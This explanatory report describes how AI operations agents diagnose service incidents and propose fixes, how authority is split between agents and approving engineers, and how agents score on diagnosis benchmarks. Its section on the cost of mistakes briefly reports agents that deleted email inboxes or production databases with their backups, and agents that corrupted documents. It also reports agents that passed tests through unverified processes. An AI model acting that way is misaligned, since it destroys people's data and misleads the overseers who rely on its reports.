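# Who decides when AI agents propose operational changes and human engineers approve them

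## What happens between an alert and an approved change?

Incident response is the work of restoring a computer service that has failed or is close to failing. Organisations that run large online services assign it to on-call engineers, who take turns being responsible for a system. When something breaks, the on-call engineer reads the system's telemetry (the measurements, logs and request traces it emits), works out what is probably wrong and makes a change, such as restarting a program or going back to an earlier version of the software.

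AI systems now do much of the reading. Amazon and Microsoft sell operational agents, which are AI systems that pursue an operational goal by choosing their own queries and tools step by step. Google has built such agents for its own services. An agent names a likely cause and proposes a fix. Often an engineer, the reviewer, must then approve, change or reject the fix. Much has already happened by then, which is easiest to see by following one incident from the start.

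### A payment service runs out of memory

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop that releases a new version of its payment service. The new version keeps objects in a cache, a store of data held in memory for quick reuse, with no limit on its size. As memory fills, the program spends more and more time on garbage collection, the routine search for memory it can free, and payment calls stall during collection. The checkout service retries the slow calls, which adds traffic and raises latency, the time a request takes, until it exceeds the shop's target.

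Two feedback loops drive this, and *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook on site reliability engineering, describes both. In the first, garbage collection uses processor time, which slows requests down. Slower requests pile up, each holding some memory, and the shortage of memory forces more garbage collection. In the second, callers retry rejected requests, which adds to the load and causes more rejections. Suppose a service can handle 10,000 requests a second and its callers send 10,100. It rejects 100. A second later those 100 come back on top of 10,100 new requests, so it rejects 200. A second after that it rejects 300, and the number keeps growing even though the rate of new requests hasn't changed.

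Zhao and colleagues define the parts of such a chain. A fault is a condition that can produce incorrect behaviour, here the cache without a limit. A symptom is an observable sign of a problem inside the system, such as the latency that sets off the alert. The impact is the consequence for users or the business, here customers abandoning their orders. The incident is the whole period in which the service misses its target or is at credible risk of missing it.

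Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest link in the chain of causes, as far as the investigation has traced it, that an operator could have done something about. Here that is the configuration of the release. A root cause need not be the first event or the component with the strangest readings, and an incident can have several. The shop's retry policy may be a second one here. Google recommends capping retries, for instance at 60 a minute for each process, and a cap like that might have kept the slow payment service from getting worse.

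### Six stages, and two ways to stop the damage

Zhao and colleagues divide incident handling into six stages, each with its own output. Detection establishes that the service is behaving abnormally, when the problem started and how severe it is. Triage groups related alerts into one incident, assigns it a severity and sends it to an owner. In the example, checkout and payments may both raise alerts, and if triage treats them as separate problems, two teams start work on the same fault.

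Localisation produces a ranked list of the services, machines, recent changes or sections of code where the cause may lie. This is hard because retries and queues carry symptoms away from their origin. For example, customers may notice trouble at checkout when checkout is only reacting to slow payments. Diagnosis then has to explain the mechanism, with evidence and a statement of what remains uncertain. Localisation may correctly identify the payment service, but the engineer has no reason to prefer one remedy to another until diagnosis shows, for instance, that the new release never empties its cache.

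Mitigation restores service, whether or not it removes the root cause. Learning, the last step, turns the confirmed outcome into something reusable, such as a new monitor, a regression test for the same bug, or a written review (a postmortem).

Real incidents do not follow this order. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* warns engineers against the instinct to look for the root cause first in a major outage. Their first job is to make the system work as well as it can, just as novice pilots learn to fly the aeroplane in an emergency before troubleshooting. Engineers should save logs and other evidence along the way for the later investigation.

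The quickest mitigation for the payment service is a restart. It clears the memory, which stops the garbage-collection stalls and lowers latency. Google lists this kind of memory spiral among the cases where restarting servers helps. But the restarted service runs the same release with the same cache, so memory starts climbing again at once. A restart can also make a cascading failure worse if the cause is an empty cache that sends every request on to the servers behind it. Google therefore advises engineers to identify the source of the failure before they restart anything, and to begin with a small part of the system.

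A rollback, which returns the service to its previous version, removes the cause. Memory stops growing because the old version never had the unlimited cache. The shop may still have to wait or temporarily cut traffic. In Google's retry example, the overload may continue even after demand falls to 9,000 requests a second, well below the limit, because the server can still be spending its capacity on requests that will fail. Zhao and colleagues therefore count recovery as complete only when latency and downstream queues are back at acceptable levels.

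Choosing between restart and rollback is harder during the outage than it looks in hindsight. The engineer sees high latency, busy processors, full memory and many retries, several of which could pass for the root cause. According to Google's account, anyone is unlikely to fully diagnose a chain this long while the outage lasts. Its suggested rule of thumb is to look at what changed recently and consider reverting it.

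### Why changes needed approval before AI

That rule works because changes break things. The release of a new version is one of the most common causes of outages, according to Hilton (2017), and Google's reliability engineers had come to assume that any release might contain a bug. The largest set of figures comes from *Implementing technology change*, the UK Financial Conduct Authority's review of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Only 1.6% of the changes led to an incident, but that still meant more than 13,000 incidents, and changes were the root cause of 24% of all the incidents that firms rated as high severity.

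A restart or rollback changes a running system, so the rules for changes apply to it as well as to the release that made it necessary. Most organisations required a second person to agree to changes long before AI agents existed. In software teams this is usually done through peer review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it goes live. Regulators often ask for separation of duties. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, explains this as a rule that someone other than the author must approve a change, so that no individual controls the whole process. The European Union has made this law for banks and other financial entities. Article 17 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 requires them to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. They must also document the expected outcome of each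 change and decide in advance how to abort it or recover from it.

Reviewing everything with equal care would be hopeless, so organisations sort changes by risk. The usual scheme comes from ITIL, a widely used set of practices for managing IT services:

- A standard change is low-risk and common, follows a set procedure and has a record of success. As ServiceNow's *Change types* explains, the organisation approves the procedure once, and later uses of it skip both peer approval and the board. Atlassian gives the replacement of a failing router with an identical one as an example.
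- A normal change needs its own assessment, in proportion to its risk, and a decision by a designated authority. For high-impact changes a change advisory board may give expert advice, according to Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's IT policy, though the current version of ITIL encourages lighter routes such as peer review and automated tests.
- An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, typically to resolve a major incident. Firms shorten the usual checks, and the EU regulation has financial entities assess and approve such changes after they have made them.

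The shop in the example might treat restarting one payment server as a standard change and a rollback during the outage as an emergency change. A cap on checkout's retries could go through as a normal change the following week.

Evidence from before AI gives little sign that human approval offers much protection. The FCA found that change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected nothing in 2019. Major changes still led to incidents 3.8% of the time, more than twice the overall rate. The boards may still have helped, since major changes are more complex to begin with and nobody counted the bad proposals that teams dropped before a meeting. However, DORA found no evidence in its 2019 data that more formal, external approval was associated with fewer failed changes, and found that it slowed delivery. DORA recommends review by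 close colleagues, backed by automated tests and monitoring.

In the FCA's data, about 1.5% of emergency changes led to a new incident, slightly below the rate for other changes. The FCA notes that some failures may have been counted as part of the incident that was already open. Fixes that agents propose during an outage are mostly emergency changes.

Engineering teams have also long combined approval with other safeguards. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* says every non-emergency rollout must proceed in stages, starting with a small fraction of traffic, so that a mistake the reviewer missed reaches few users.

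### What an agent adds

Engineers used automation in incident response for years before agents arrived. The industry calls these tools AIOps, and they do things like score telemetry for anomalies or rank suspect services. Most are fixed pipelines that run the same inputs through the same steps in every incident. Agents are new, according to Zhao and colleagues, because they choose each query based on what the last one returned. Faced with the shop's slow checkout, an agent could pull request traces and find that payment calls take up most of the time. It would then check the payment service's memory, see it climbing steadily, and look in the deployment records, where it would find the new release. It can also stop and hand over to a person when the evidence does not show which of the remaining explanations is right.

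AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published a similar worked case for its DevOps Agent. A checkout service slows down at peak traffic, and the agent investigates three possible explanations at once. Someone had pushed a configuration change 20 minutes before the slowdown, but it affected only how much detail the logs record. The payment gateway was also slow, but it had slowed down after checkout did. The pool of database connections was at 94% of capacity. Its rise coincided exactly with the start of the slowdown and nothing contradicted this explanation, so AWS calls it the root cause. An engineer in a hurry might have stopped at the configuration change. But a match in timing doesn't prove the cause, and by Zhao and colleagues' definition the search may be incomplete, since something must have filled the pool.

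*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google system that intercepts an alert and has about two minutes to query monitoring data, logs, records of recent changes and dependency maps before a person sees the alert. Another system gives the on-call engineer a single hypothesis with steps for checking it. In a controlled comparison, that hypothesis cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. This figure measures how quickly service was restored, not how often the hypothesis was correct.

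The reviewer receives a short document. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* includes an example for a high-memory alert that arrives at 3:47 a.m. The agent reports that memory is at 94% and has been climbing since 1:30, that there have been no recent deployments, and that a restart resolved a similar problem in January. It recommends a restart, and below the recommendation are two buttons, Approve and Deny. A sample in Microsoft's *Run modes* also lists the expected side effect, 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The recommendation depends on the evidence. In an example from Microsoft's overview of the same product, the agent checks logs, metrics and recent deployments, finds a memory leak and suggests a rollback.

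The plans in AWS's worked case are fuller, with a strategy, step-by-step instructions, checks to run beforehand, success criteria and a way to undo the change. At that time, the engineer carried out the plan by hand. AWS has since renamed the product AWS Ops Agent and enabled it to carry out operations itself. It now proposes the exact operation, the resource it will touch and the rollback steps, and runs nothing until someone approves. Vendors have drawn up scales of authority for how far such permissions should extend.

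### Two judgements behind one button

An engineer who presses Approve accepts both that the diagnosis is right and that the action is safe to take now, but one can be true without the other. Suppose the agent correctly blames the new payment release and proposes a rollback. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that where teams release many changes in quick succession, going back to the last good version may also remove security patches and bug fixes that arrived in between. The rollback may then do harm even though the diagnosis is right. An agent might also wrongly blame the network and propose restarting one payment server, which does no damage and even helps for an hour.

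The two judgements also need different evidence. Safety depends on the current state of the system. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of taking a group of servers out of service, which is much riskier during a regional traffic peak than on a quiet night. Software can check much of this. At Google, a separate component carries out a dry run before an action runs (a rehearsal that shows what the change would do without making it) and verifies that there is enough spare capacity, that the action relates to an open incident and that no other action conflicts with it. A rollback of the wrong service could still pass all these checks.

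To judge whether the diagnosis is right, the reviewer needs to know what happened earlier and why, and has to rely mostly on the agent's own account. Zhao and colleagues warn that a coherent explanation does not establish that the diagnosis is correct or the fix is safe. Microsoft's restart request lists a symptom, a negative finding about deployments and a remedy that worked before, but it names no cause. An engineer can reasonably approve it, because a minute of downtime is acceptable when memory is at 94%. But if January's problem was the same one, its return is a reason to doubt that the restart fixed it. In Microsoft's example, memory drops to 42% after the restart and the agent marks the incident as resolved. The shop's payment service would show the same recovery after a restart, even though its cache would still have no limit.

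## How is authority divided between agent and engineer?

Microsoft's agent collects the evidence, interprets it and chooses a restart before it shows an engineer the Approve button. In 2000, the human factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that designers choose the level of automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. A designer can automate each one fully, partly or not at all. Microsoft's agent performs the first two itself, suggests a decision for the third, and waits for the engineer's approval before the fourth.

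A high setting for one function doesn't imply a high setting for the others. A watchdog program that restarts any frozen server has complete authority over that action but can diagnose almost nothing. An agent might also trace a long chain of causes correctly and have no permission to change anything. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure a system's autonomy by the authority it exercises, not by the size of its model, the fluency of its explanations or the number of agents working together.

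They also express this as a formula. At each step the agent makes one decision, which may be a query, a test, an action, a handover to a person or a decision to stop. Any action must come from an allowed set, which contains the actions the agent may take without a new human decision. New evidence can change which decision the agent makes, but it can't enlarge the set. For example, after more log queries an agent may become almost certain that the new payment release caused the shop's outage, but it still can't roll the release back on its own unless rollbacks are in the set.

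### Two scales that share their numbers

Two current scales sort the possible divisions of authority into levels from L0 to L4. Google uses one for its own agents and defines the levels by five functions: monitoring, investigation, approval, actuation (carrying out the change) and self-direction (working through several steps without a fixed plan). Zhao and colleagues drew up the other to classify research systems. Both scales refer to bounded actions, which are changes whose targets, parameters and size are limited in advance.

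| Level | Google | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Manual: software monitors the system. The engineer investigates, approves and carries out every change. | Offline analytic: the system scores, classifies or ranks the data it receives. The engineer interprets the result and acts. |
| L1 | Assisted: the agent investigates and makes suggestions. The engineer approves a change and makes it by hand. | Copilot: the system retrieves, summarises, explains and recommends. The engineer selects the evidence and makes the change. |
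| L2 | Partial autonomy: the agent investigates, and carries out a change once the engineer approves it. | Read-only investigator: the agent chooses its own queries but changes nothing. The engineer approves its conclusions and every change. |
| L3 | High autonomy: the agent takes bounded actions in well-defined situations without approval. The engineer handles new kinds of problem. | Supervised operator: the agent prepares or carries out a bounded action that the engineer has explicitly approved. |
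| L4 | Full autonomy: the agent plans a series of actions, watches their effects and adapts until the system is stable. | Bounded closed loop: the agent detects, investigates and takes reversible actions from a pre-approved list. The engineer sets the policy and reviews exceptions. |

Google's table labels the approval column "Mitigate" and lists "Human" there at L2. This is confusing because at that level the human approves the mitigation but software carries it out.

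The same level number can mean different powers on different scales. Google's L2 is roughly equivalent to Zhao and colleagues' L3, since in both the agent changes a running system after an engineer agrees. An L2 agent on Google's scale therefore has write authority (permission to change the system), subject to approval, while an L2 agent on Zhao and colleagues' scale has only read authority (permission to inspect it). A buyer who compares two products by level alone could confuse these two kinds of agent.

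Google's L1 covers both the copilot and the read-only investigator, because Google's scale doesn't distinguish by who chose the queries. Google's L3 is close to the bounded closed loop at the top of the other scale. Google's L4 has no real counterpart there. An L4 agent would handle incidents that no simple playbook covers, try another remedy if the first failed, and manage the incident until the system was stable. Zhao and colleagues think greater authority is more likely to take the form of many narrow permissions than of one universal operator.

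The scales also differ in how they treat human approval. Zhao and colleagues treat supervised operation as a separate level. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe approval at Google's L2 as a short-lived stage while engineers learn to trust the safety checks, or as a fallback when a check fails.

### The level with no evaluated system

Zhao and colleagues applied their scale to 22 systems built on language models. They classified each system by the behaviour its developers had tested, not by what its design might allow. Fourteen were copilots, six were read-only investigators, two were bounded closed loops, and none were supervised operators.

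The copilots included Xpert, which recommends the next diagnostic query but leaves the engineer to run it. RCAgent, which its developers built into a workflow at Alibaba Cloud, counted as a read-only investigator because it chooses its own tools as it goes. The two closed loops, Nissist and STRATUS, both deal with mitigation. Nissist works from troubleshooting guides, automatically carrying out the steps its software supports and handing the others to an on-call engineer. Its developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS is a team of agents that can undo its own changes, and its developers tested it on interactive benchmarks.

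None of the 22 evaluations tested the agent and engineer together at the level where the agent proposes a change, the engineer approves it and the agent carries it out. AWS and Microsoft both sell agents that work this way, but the evaluations didn't measure how often the engineer stops a wrong fix or rejects a right one. Results from the neighbouring levels are a poor substitute. Read-only agents can score well on diagnosis without anyone approving a change, and closed-loop agents are scored on changes that no one reviewed, so their results can't show what a reviewer would have caught.

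The gap arises partly from how Zhao and colleagues classify systems. They rate each system by the strongest behaviour tested, and if developers tested it at two adjacent levels, they use the higher one. Nissist shares incident work with an engineer, and its developers call it a copilot in their paper's title, but it counts as L4 because some of its steps run without approval. A rule based on typical behaviour might have put it lower.

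The definition of the levels can also place a system at a lower level. Zhao and colleagues define a level by the strongest thing a system does without a new human decision. Under a strict reading, an agent that waits for approval has only investigated and prepared. LLexus, an incident assistant that requires human approval for every change to a service, therefore counts as a read-only investigator. Another system writes scripts for configuring servers. Its developers eventually want supervised execution, but they tested only whether the scripts worked, so it counts as a copilot.

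Zhao and colleagues looked for research papers and for industrial systems with a published evaluation, and they excluded claims made only in marketing. Neither the AWS agent nor the Microsoft agent is among the 22 systems. An empty level in the audit is therefore little evidence of how many companies work this way, but it does mean there is almost no published test evidence of how well the arrangement performs.

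Zhao and colleagues explain that evidence becomes more limited as agents gain authority because testing an agent that acts on a production system exposes the system to the errors the test is meant to measure. Testing supervised operation also requires engineers to do the reviewing, while a closed loop can run through a benchmark without any.

### How Google splits approval

Google's AI Operator responds first to production alerts and investigates several possible causes in parallel before selecting a mitigation. For critical operations, an engineer must review and accept the mitigation before it runs (L2 on Google's scale), but AI Operator acts alone on minor incidents (L3).

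After a mitigation, AI Operator waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If the incident continues, it investigates again and forms a new plan. If it can't identify the root cause, or the situation falls outside its operating limits, it hands the incident to an engineer along with the full history of its investigation. Engineers can also comment on each step of the investigation or redirect the agent, so they can influence a proposal before they decide whether to approve it.

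The division of authority can change from one moment to the next. The separate component that carries out dry runs also assesses the risk of each proposed change. If AI Operator requests to act alone at L3, but this component finds a raised risk score or an abnormal production system state, it downgrades the request to L2 and asks an engineer to approve the change.

The split saves engineers from reviewing every routine restart, but if the software wrongly rates a dangerous change as minor, no engineer sees the change before it runs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents. They don't say how many of those needed approval, or exactly how Google distinguishes critical changes from minor ones.

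### What AWS and Microsoft allow by default

On 25 August 2026, AWS gave its agent the ability to make changes. That day's entry in *What's new*, AWS's log of updates to the product, lists read-only actions as available by default and actions that create or modify resources as disabled. To enable changes, a customer has to register a role for the agent in each account and then switch the feature on. The agent can never do more in an account than its role there allows.

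In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) tested the feature on two demonstration faults three days after the launch. For the first, Takayama deleted a firewall rule that a database needed to accept connections. The agent produced a plan to restore the rule, but the product blocked the action because it wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. The second fault was a missing network route. The agent requested approval, Takayama gave it, and the agent added the route. The application recovered.

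AWS's guide, which Takayama quotes, requires an operator to approve every change at the time it runs. The agent then receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation. The agent refuses some operations even when the customer's role permits them and an operator has approved them. For example, it will not delete servers, storage buckets or database tables, because AWS wants operators to do that under their own credentials. Authority over a change is therefore split among AWS, the customer and the engineer on duty, and AWS can overrule the other two.

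AWS has since let engineers approve a mitigation plan in smaller parts. According to its *Document history*, AWS added instructions on 2 December 2026 for running a plan one stage at a time, stopping it partway and rolling back its changes.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has two modes. In Review mode, it proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator's decision. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports what it did. New agents default to Review, but the incident response plans that customers create have a separate setting, which defaults to Autonomous.

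This reverses an earlier version of Microsoft's documentation, in which incident response plans defaulted to Review. In that version, no plan could run autonomously while the agent as a whole was set to Review. The agent's mode now applies only to plans that have no mode of their own.

Microsoft still recommends Review mode for production incidents, even though the default is Autonomous. If a team sets up a plan for its live payment service and doesn't change the mode, the agent may restart the service without asking anyone. However, the agent also needs permission to access the server. If it lacks that permission, it asks a user for temporary access, even in Autonomous mode.

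In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post messages to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval, unless the customer adds rules for those tools.

Microsoft suggests that customers start in Review mode and watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks. They can then switch to Autonomous mode for the kinds of incident where they always approve the recommendations. The weakness of this advice is that approval records look the same whether an engineer checks each proposal and finds it correct or approves everything without reading it. Google bases the equivalent decision on how often an agent's answers match those that human experts have verified.

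### How much authority organisations say they give

A survey for Cisco, which sells network equipment, suggests that many companies already let agents act without an engineer's approval. The research firm Omdia surveyed 1,000 IT and network operations leaders. *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role* (Desmond, 2026) reports that 51% said they use agents in production to take corrective action in real time, 80% were comfortable with giving AI a "high or fully autonomous role" in network operations, and 84% expected a fully AI-led operating model within twelve months.

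That 80% combines two groups. Some 56% of respondents were comfortable only if a human approves the actions, which is L2 on Google's scale and supervised operation on Zhao and colleagues' scale. The other 24% would accept network actions without human oversight. Yet 82% were comfortable with AI making production changes on its own in some categories. These answers are compatible if respondents want human approval as a general rule but would waive it for particular kinds of change.

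Other reports describe a more cautious industry. LeMagIT's *AIOps pour le réseau* (2026) finds that agents still mainly advise network teams, who trust them but verify their work, although autonomous systems are gaining ground as networks become more complex. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) gives figures from Bob Laliberte, an analyst at TheCube Research, who surveyed 330 IT professionals in May 2026 about their use of AI in networking decisions:

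- 1.2% used it only for alerts.
- 10% used it only for recommendations.
- 60% used recommendations together with automation that a person triggers.
- 28.5% used it for autonomous actions.

In his earlier surveys, Laliberte usually found about 20% using AI for alerts, 60% for recommendations and 20% for autonomous actions. Full autonomy has therefore grown, but in the most common arrangement by far, software carries out a change after a person approves it. This arrangement closely resembles the level at which Zhao and colleagues found no evaluated system.

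Cisco's 51% and Laliberte's 28.5% may be compatible. Laliberte's percentages add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that each respondent chose one category. A company whose agent adjusts wireless settings by itself but needs approval for anything else could be counted in both Cisco's 51% and Laliberte's 60%. It is also unclear from Desmond's account of the Cisco survey whether an engineer approved the corrective actions first. Laliberte's figures are therefore a better guide to how many companies let agents act alone, though they are also self-reported.

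In a second vendor's survey, support for agents depended heavily on how the question was worded. *Balancing trust and control to unlock AI-powered networking* (Nispel, 2026) reports that 89% of leaders would trust agents to take specific, narrow network actions without human oversight, while only 10% would allow fully autonomous decision-making. Nispel is head of AI engineering at Extreme Networks, which, like Cisco, sells networking products, so both vendors have a commercial interest in showing that customers are ready for agents. Even so, both surveys found far more support for handing over particular actions than for removing human oversight.

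### Speed against the cost of a mistake

The argument for giving agents more authority starts with workload. ITmedia's *ネットワーク運用、AIにどこまで任せる？* (2026) reports further results from the Cisco survey, whose respondents worked at organisations with at least 500 employees. The average organisation received about 4,100 alerts and other monitoring events a day, more than half of them about the network. By the survey's calculation, investigating and dealing with all the network alerts by hand would take about 100 IT specialists. Staff closed about 46% of these alerts, or more than 900 a day, without investigation.

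These numbers strongly support automated investigation, but support automated change less. An agent with read-only access could examine all 900 neglected alerts. About 45% of the time spent investigating alerts went to false alarms, and a change made in response to a false alarm is unlikely to help. The finding most relevant to approval is that 57% of respondents said their change management process was too slow for the response times they needed.

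Google expects this pressure to grow. Papapanagiotou and colleagues project that AI coding tools will let developers work up to four times as fast, and argue that agents must take on mitigation to keep the cost of operations level. According to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told the company's annual conference that many firms still have people approve agents' actions one at a time, which limits what the technology can do for them. AWS's own operations agent also needs a person to approve each action. Garman proposes a new service that derives rules from a company's processes and policies and enforces them outside the agent's control.

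The main concern about letting agents act autonomously is what happens when they are wrong. In Laliberte's survey, 59.7% of respondents said the biggest barrier to autonomous action was trust, or the time needed to validate the technology and become comfortable with it. TechTarget mentions two recent cases in which agents deleted entire email inboxes, or production databases and their backups. It also cites an April 2026 Microsoft Research report in which agents built on leading models corrupted documents 25% of the time, on average, during 20-step tasks. Repairing a network is different from editing documents, but it can also take many steps, and an early mistake affects everything that follows.

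Jason Lovelace, who leads outbound product management at IBM, told a conference that AI with 80% accuracy is not good enough for a network, according to TechTarget's *Why AI in network operations requires human judgment* (2026). He said the aim is to maintain or improve on "three nines", which means 99.9% availability, or less than nine hours of downtime a year. But accuracy and availability are different measures, and a wrong diagnosis causes no downtime if an engineer rejects it or the resulting change is harmless. Lovelace's comparison therefore supports checking a diagnosis before acting on it, but it doesn't show that a person has to do the checking every time.

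His other argument concerns local knowledge. An agent needs to know how a particular network fits together before it can tell whether an alert is the underlying problem or only a symptom. Giving the agent more information does not fully solve this, because too much context, he warns, can make it less accurate. An engineer may also know things that telemetry does not show, such as that a contractor was working on a cable that morning.

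The two sides also disagree about engineers' skills. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the scale of operations, and want engineers to design safety limits and judge agents' performance instead. Zhao and colleagues list the loss of routine practice among the established risks of automation. At Google's L3, the agent handles well-defined incidents and engineers handle novel ones, so engineers face the hardest failures with less practice on ordinary ones.

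Supporters of autonomy reply that people make mistakes too. Zeus Kerravala, an industry analyst whom Desmond quotes, expects agents to make far fewer than people, and compares agents to driverless cars. But fewer mistakes would not be enough if each did more damage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, who favour more autonomy, warn that an agent's speed and scale can make a failure spread faster and much further than a human operator's error would.

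## How often do agents name the right cause?

The strongest agents in the newest large comparison, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), name the faulty component first in about 87% of cases. Those results, from October 2026, used two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, where an agent has to list every component that contributed to a failure, the best score was 56.2% in late November 2026. Both figures depend on which incidents the testers chose and which answers they accepted as correct, so neither is the chance that a proposal in production is right.

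### How researchers build a diagnosis test

A diagnosis benchmark is a fixed set of incidents with known causes. Researchers usually create the incidents themselves. They set up a demonstration application, such as an online shop made of many small services, send it artificial traffic and then break one part, for example by using up a server's memory. They save the telemetry from before and during the fault, and the agent has to identify the fault from that telemetry.

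Other benchmarks use past incidents and treat the cause that the company's engineers recorded as the correct answer. These incidents are more realistic, but the recorded cause may be wrong or incomplete.

Bi and colleagues took 90 cases from eight public datasets, most of them with faults introduced on purpose. For each case, the agent receives the period of the incident, an earlier period for comparison, a list of components and the telemetry. It returns a ranked list of suspected causes and scores a point if the first is a true cause. A random ranking puts a true cause first in 5.5% of cases.

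In one case, the network address of a shop's inventory service no longer pointed to any running copy of it. Inventory produced no errors because no requests reached it, but the cart service logged hundreds of refused connections. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, solved the case through Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. It wrote code to compare every component before and during the fault, and found the refused connections. It then read the logs from around that moment. Inventory was still serving requests at 01:59:22, and cart's calls failed from 01:59:23.

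The same model got the case wrong inside Flow-of-Action, an agent that follows written procedures. The procedure it matched to the incident had no step for reading logs, so it blamed the cart service. An engineer who approved restarting that service on the agent's advice would not have fixed the problem.

This pattern held across the 90 cases. With three mid-tier models, setups that left the investigation to the model averaged 65–77%, while five published agents with partly fixed procedures averaged 16–53%. The table shows the share of cases in which each model named a true cause first. In the "one call" setup, the model reads a prepared package of evidence and answers once. The SQL agent writes its own database queries, and Codex writes its own analysis code.

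| Model | One call | SQL agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60.0% | 71.1% | not run |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.6% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 57.8% | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | not run | 86.7% |

The budget didn't cover Anthropic's Fable and Opus models, so the best agents of late 2026 may do better than this.

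An average also hides how much a weaker model's results vary between runs. GPT-6 Luna in Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three runs over the same cases. For about a third of the cases, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, compared with only 7–8% for GPT-6.1 Sol. An on-call engineer normally sees one run, and a second run of the weaker model might well have named a different cause.

Giving the model more time to reason added only two to four percentage points and took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Speed need not be an obstacle, though, since GPT-6.1 Sol with the SQL agent took 45 seconds per case, well within the two minutes that Google allows its agent before a person sees the alert.

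Agents did worse when the fault was in a server rather than in a service running on it. With the mid-tier models, Codex averaged 81.4% on service faults and 63.6% on server faults. On server faults, the agents mentioned the right server in 85–90% of runs but mostly blamed a program running on it, and restarting that program would not fix the server.

The best agent overall is also not necessarily the best for a particular system. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) audited this problem across 11 subsystems in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, because engineers often read the winner of a combined ranking as a recommendation for their own system. Bi and colleagues' results show why that is risky, since Flow-of-Action beat Codex by 72.2% to 66.7% on one dataset but lost by 28.6% to 65.5% on another.

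Scores also go out of date quickly. OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems and more than 68 GB of telemetry. When it came out, the best model, Claude 3.5, solved 11.34% of the failures with an agent designed for the task. Huang, Lyu and colleagues later ran the same agent with GPT-5.5 and got 31.8% (*From General Agents to RCA Experts*, 2026). In Codex, GPT-5.5 reached 44.9% and GLM-5.2 reached 46.1%. The GPT-6 models are newer than any of these.

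### When the agent has to find every cause

ITBench-AA uses snapshots of incidents on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run services across groups of servers. According to ConfigDeck's report on the launch, an agent must find every true cause, so one that finds only one of two fails the task. Naming wrong causes also lowers the score, so an agent can't succeed by listing everything.

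GPT-5.6 Sol led in late November 2026 with 56.2%, ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in May, 47%, according to Artificial Analysis. GPT-6 Astra is also on the November leaderboard, so it must have scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it named a true cause first in 86.7% of Bi and colleagues' cases.

Much of that gap probably comes from the scoring. Bi and colleagues' collection includes five cases from the IBM dataset behind ITBench-AA, and on those Codex named a true cause first 80% of the time, even with weaker models. Five cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that agents often find one cause and fail to list all of them.

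Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, measured the difference directly by scoring the same answers in several ways. They used 500 cases with deliberate faults. Starting from each fault, they traced its effects forward from service to service until they reached the symptom. This gave them a verified path to compare with the agent's explanation. Averaged over 11 frontier models:

- In 76.0% of cases, the agent named at least one service that was truly at fault.
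- In 61.5%, it also connected that service to the symptom by a verified path.
- In 20.7%, it named exactly the right set of causes.

Suppose an engineer receives 100 proposals from agents like these. In 76 of them, the agent correctly names at least one service as a cause. About 14 of those 76 lack a sound explanation of how the fault produced the symptom. In about 55 of the 76, the list of causes is wrong because it omits a cause or includes something that wasn't one.

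So a reviewer who confirms that the named service is broken has checked only the part that agents usually get right. The fix may still leave another cause in place or change a healthy service. The verified path also matters because, in the payment example, an agent could correctly blame the payment service but wrongly attribute the slowdown to a surge in customers. It would then propose more servers when the shop needed a rollback.

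Fang and colleagues published these averages in June 2026, and newer models will probably do better. The 56.2% on ITBench-AA is a more current guide to how well agents find every cause, though it comes from different incidents.

Agents also often name the right cause without gathering all the evidence needed to confirm it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) contains 754 cases covering 57 types of fault and lists the evidence required for each cause. The best of eleven models scored 78% on one demonstration application and 68% on another. GPT-5, now an older model, named the right cause without gathering all the required evidence in 33.1% of cases on the first application and 29.4% on the second.

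Coding agents do something similar. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their software tests, depending on the model, did so through a chaotic or unverified process. An agent that guesses well on familiar faults may do worse on unfamiliar ones, and this risk doesn't show up in a score based only on final answers.

### Wrong causes that read well

In some benchmarks, the answer is a written explanation rather than a component name, which is much harder to score. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause and asked eight models to identify it from the title and a short summary. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 and six smaller open models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama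 and Mistral families.

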